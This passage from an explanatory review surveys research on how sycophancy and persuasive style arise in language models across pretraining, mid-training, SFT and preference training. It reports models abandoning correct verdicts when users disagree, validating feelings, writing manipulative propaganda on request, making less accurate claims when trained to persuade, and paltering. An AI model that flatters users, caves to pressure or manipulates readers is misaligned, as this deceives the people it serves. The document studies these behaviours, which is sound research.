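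The apparent role of pretraining depends on the test, since base models were the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on the other two. The ELEPHANT average also combines different habits, including validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's framing. On open-ended advice questions, OLMo 3 validated feelings in 26% of its answers as a base model and 84% after SFT, compared with 19% for people. But the base model already accepted the user's framing in 86% of its answers, compared with 63% for people. Accepting the user's framing may therefore come from ordinary text, while validating feelings seems to come mostly from SFT.

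Base models are hard to test because they often ramble or repeat themselves. Yang and colleagues calculated the base models' ELEPHANT scores from only the coherent answers, which made up between 15% and 48% of the total. In another test, models judged a dispute twice, once from each party's side. The OLMo 3 base model told both parties they were not at fault in 99% of cases, and the SmolLM3 base model did so in 0.1%. Each model gave almost the same verdict every time, so neither figure measures flattery.

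Preference training may also have had an indirect influence. Much of the SFT data came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, and a small model that imitates their answers could pick up their sycophancy. Yang and colleagues say they could not rule this out.

### When models start to give way

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. In each trial, the model reads a short account of something the narrator did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees or makes a harmless remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The main measure is

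capitulation = P(verdict reversed | user disagrees) − P(verdict reversed | harmless remark)

where P is the probability, averaged over both first verdicts. The subtraction matters because weak models change their answers for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B reversed 46% of verdicts after the harmless remark. SycEval, as Yang and colleagues ran it, has no such control, so part of the base models' high scores on it may be instability.

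Most of the 30 lines already gave way before post-training, but the timing varied:

- K2-Horizon 3.7B did so at its first published checkpoint, with no clear trend over the rest of pretraining and mid-training.
- OLMo 3 7B changed abruptly when its developers added instruction data in mid-training. Capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps.
- Apertus v1 8B, a Swiss open model, stayed low until SFT, when capitulation rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

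Post-training then raised capitulation in some model lines and lowered it in others, by a median of 0.11. One version of OLMo 3 capitulated less often than its base model, while another version trained to reason at length capitulated more often.

Writing the first verdict for the model makes checkpoints comparable, but a model may defend an answer more firmly when it gave that answer itself. Huang and Cai describe an anonymous study, *Locating sycophancy across training stages in open language models*, in which models had to defend correct answers they had given themselves. Base models rarely gave up such answers after a bare challenge, and the behaviour appeared after post-training. So the claim that yielding precedes post-training may not hold for every kind of yielding.

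Post-training also largely determines which questions a model changes its answer to when someone disagrees. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In the peanut case, disagreement raised the probability of reversing the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model. A base model's behaviour showed which verdicts were unstable even without disagreement, but it otherwise predicted little about which verdicts disagreement would change in the models trained from it, except in a few that skipped SFT.

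An auditor can use a model's preference-training checkpoint to predict which questions the final model will give way on under pressure. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of questions on which the final model gave way most. A list from its own preference-training checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a different model with the same base and an expected 20% for random choice. A developer who filtered a corpus and tested only the base model would therefore not know which questions the finished assistant would get wrong under pressure.

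### Dialogue or persuasive prose?

The timing of the rise in OLMo 3's capitulation suggests a role for dialogue data at least as much as for persuasive web pages. By the end of its first pretraining stage, the model had trained on trillions of tokens of web text, presumably including many editorials and advertisements, yet its capitulation was modest. Capitulation rose when the training data began to include instructions and replies. The rise was specific to conversations in which the assistant had already answered. When the user gave an opinion in the first message, OLMo 3 followed it to almost the same extent before and after the change.

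An editorial shows a writer trying to change the reader's mind, whereas a sycophantic transcript shows an assistant adapting to the user's opinion. A model could learn every slogan in a party newspaper without encountering an example of someone abandoning a correct answer because a stranger objected. Transcripts in which an assistant apologises and changes its correct answer provide such examples.

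Other evidence complicates this explanation. Apertus had some instruction-style text in its pretraining corpus but hardly gave way to users until SFT. OLMo 3's mid-training changed other things besides the instruction data. A model that follows conversations better may also respond more to everything a user says, including valid corrections. OLMo 3 already deferred to opinions in a first message before it saw the new data, so ordinary pretraining had taught it some deference. Huang and Cai say they can identify when in training the changes occur, but not which ingredient causes them.

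### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a trait inside a model. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. To find one in a base model, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had it continue texts about a character called Alex. One set of prompts gave Alex the trait and another gave Alex its opposite. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not fit the description. The vector is then

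v = (mean activation in texts with the trait) − (mean activation in texts with its opposite)

To test a vector, the researchers added it to the activations while a model was writing and measured whether the trait became stronger in the output.

They tried this for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour was still weak at the end. The vectors may have existed earlier, but the method needs a model that can write coherent text. The earliest vectors were only loosely aligned with those from the end of pretraining (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction), but they still influenced the finished assistant. In Apertus, vectors were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

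A working vector shows that a model can represent and portray a trait, not that it has the trait. OLMo 3 had a sycophancy vector long before the jump that Huang and Cai measured. The vectors for evil and sycophancy had less effect after preference training than after SFT, so preference training seems to have made both traits harder to bring out.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural place to intervene, for example by filtering data, but they did not filter any data themselves and do not identify which data form the vectors. Because the vectors appeared so early, a filter might have to remove nearly every portrayal of flattery to prevent them from forming. That could also make the model worse at recognising flattery, just as toxicity filters made models worse at recognising abuse.

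Developers can also use these vectors to score training data. Yang and colleagues ran samples from each training stage through the finished models and calculated

score = (mean activation for the text − mean activation for all sampled training text) · v

where v is a sycophancy vector scaled to length 1. A positive score means that a text lies further along the sycophancy direction than the average. In OLMo 3, the averages were −0.077 for pretraining text, −0.021 for mid-training, 0.052 for SFT and 0.066 for preference data. Web text scored lowest in all three models, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each were SFT datasets. SFT also exposed the models to between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training did.

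These scores are weak evidence about where sycophancy comes from. The researchers scored only the assistant's replies in chat data but every token in web pages, so format may explain much of the gap between the two. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of arithmetic problems, including one about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, weighing his cows. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring texts tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". A filter based on this vector would probably delete many harmless school exercises.

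Testing only partly validated the vector. Adding it raised sycophancy from 23 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 in SmolLM3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. The preference data somewhat favour sycophancy, since preferred answers scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three models.

### Propaganda on request

The evidence about persuasive style comes mainly from finished models. For *When Agents Persuade*, researchers asked three models to write propaganda based on the main points of 1,000 news articles, such as Bahrain's readiness to welcome more Filipino workers. They told the models to take an extreme position, use only facts that supported it and try to manipulate the reader. A detector classed 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, compared with 77% for Llama 3.1. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused.

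A second detector counted techniques in these articles and in propaganda written by people.

| Technique, compared with human writers | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | About twice as much | No clear difference |
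| Name calling | Similar | About half as much | About a third as much |

The comparison is uneven because the models, unlike the human writers, were told to be extreme. When the researchers asked for neutral news, all three models used less loaded language, name calling and exaggeration than people did in non-propaganda articles. The models' style depended heavily on the request, and neither prompt shows how they would write an ordinary editorial for a user.

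The first detector agreed closely with three human annotators about whether an article was propaganda, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.97. The technique detector was less reliable. Its weighted kappa was 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language, but only 0.40 to 0.52 for flag-waving, appeals to fear and name calling, and as low as 0.27 for exaggeration. The researchers dropped a sixth technique, doubt, because agreement was poor. The detector flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language, and someone "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. Large differences, such as the one in GPT-4o's use of appeals to fear, are therefore more trustworthy than small ones.

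The further training that made Llama 3.1 produce less propaganda also removed most of its persuasive style. The average number of persuasion techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 5.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 5.3 after DPO and 1.8 after ORPO. The pretraining was the same in every case, as it was when preference training increased the shopping assistant's paltering. How these models respond to requests for propaganda is therefore a poor guide to how much propaganda their pretraining data contained.

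### Training a model to persuade

A persuasive style is also different from success at persuading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how much 19 models changed the views of almost 77,000 people in conversations about 707 political issues. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model.

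The most effective methods got models to pack their messages with factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate. A classifier that looks for slogans and appeals to fear would probably miss much of this. The result suggests that developers who want a less manipulative assistant should look closely at what post-training rewards, since a reward for changing minds can favour false claims.

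### What would identify the cause

None of these checkpoint and persuasion studies varied the share of manipulative writing in pretraining and then measured sycophancy or persuasive style. The experiments that added scripted state media to a model's training measured shifts in stance instead. So we don't know whether a corpus with less propaganda would produce a less sycophantic or less manipulative assistant.

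OLMo 3 offers a convenient place to start. Its capitulation rose within 2,000 steps, so researchers could restart from the checkpoint just before the rise and train several short branches, each with the same number of tokens:

| Branch | Text added to a common base of web pages | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control | More general web pages | Whether further training alone raises capitulation |
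| Persuasive prose | Editorials, advertisements and propaganda | Whether one-way persuasion teaches a model to give way |
| Ordinary dialogue | The original instruction data | Whether dialogue reproduces the rise |
| Firm dialogue | The same data, edited so that the assistant changes its answer only for a good reason | Whether the assistant's example matters, or only the format |

If both dialogue branches showed the same rise, the conversational format would be the more likely cause, and removing flattering replies would achieve little. If only ordinary dialogue produced the rise, developers should edit its flattering replies before they pay to filter editorials. As in the removal experiment proposed earlier, researchers should include valid corrections in the tests and repeat the tests after giving every branch the same post-training.

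These branches would show only how text affects a model late in training, when it has already been trained on a great deal of persuasive prose. Measuring the effect of that prose from the beginning requires training models from scratch, as in the removal experiment. Adding tests of capitulation and persuasive writing to that experiment would take little compute compared with the training.
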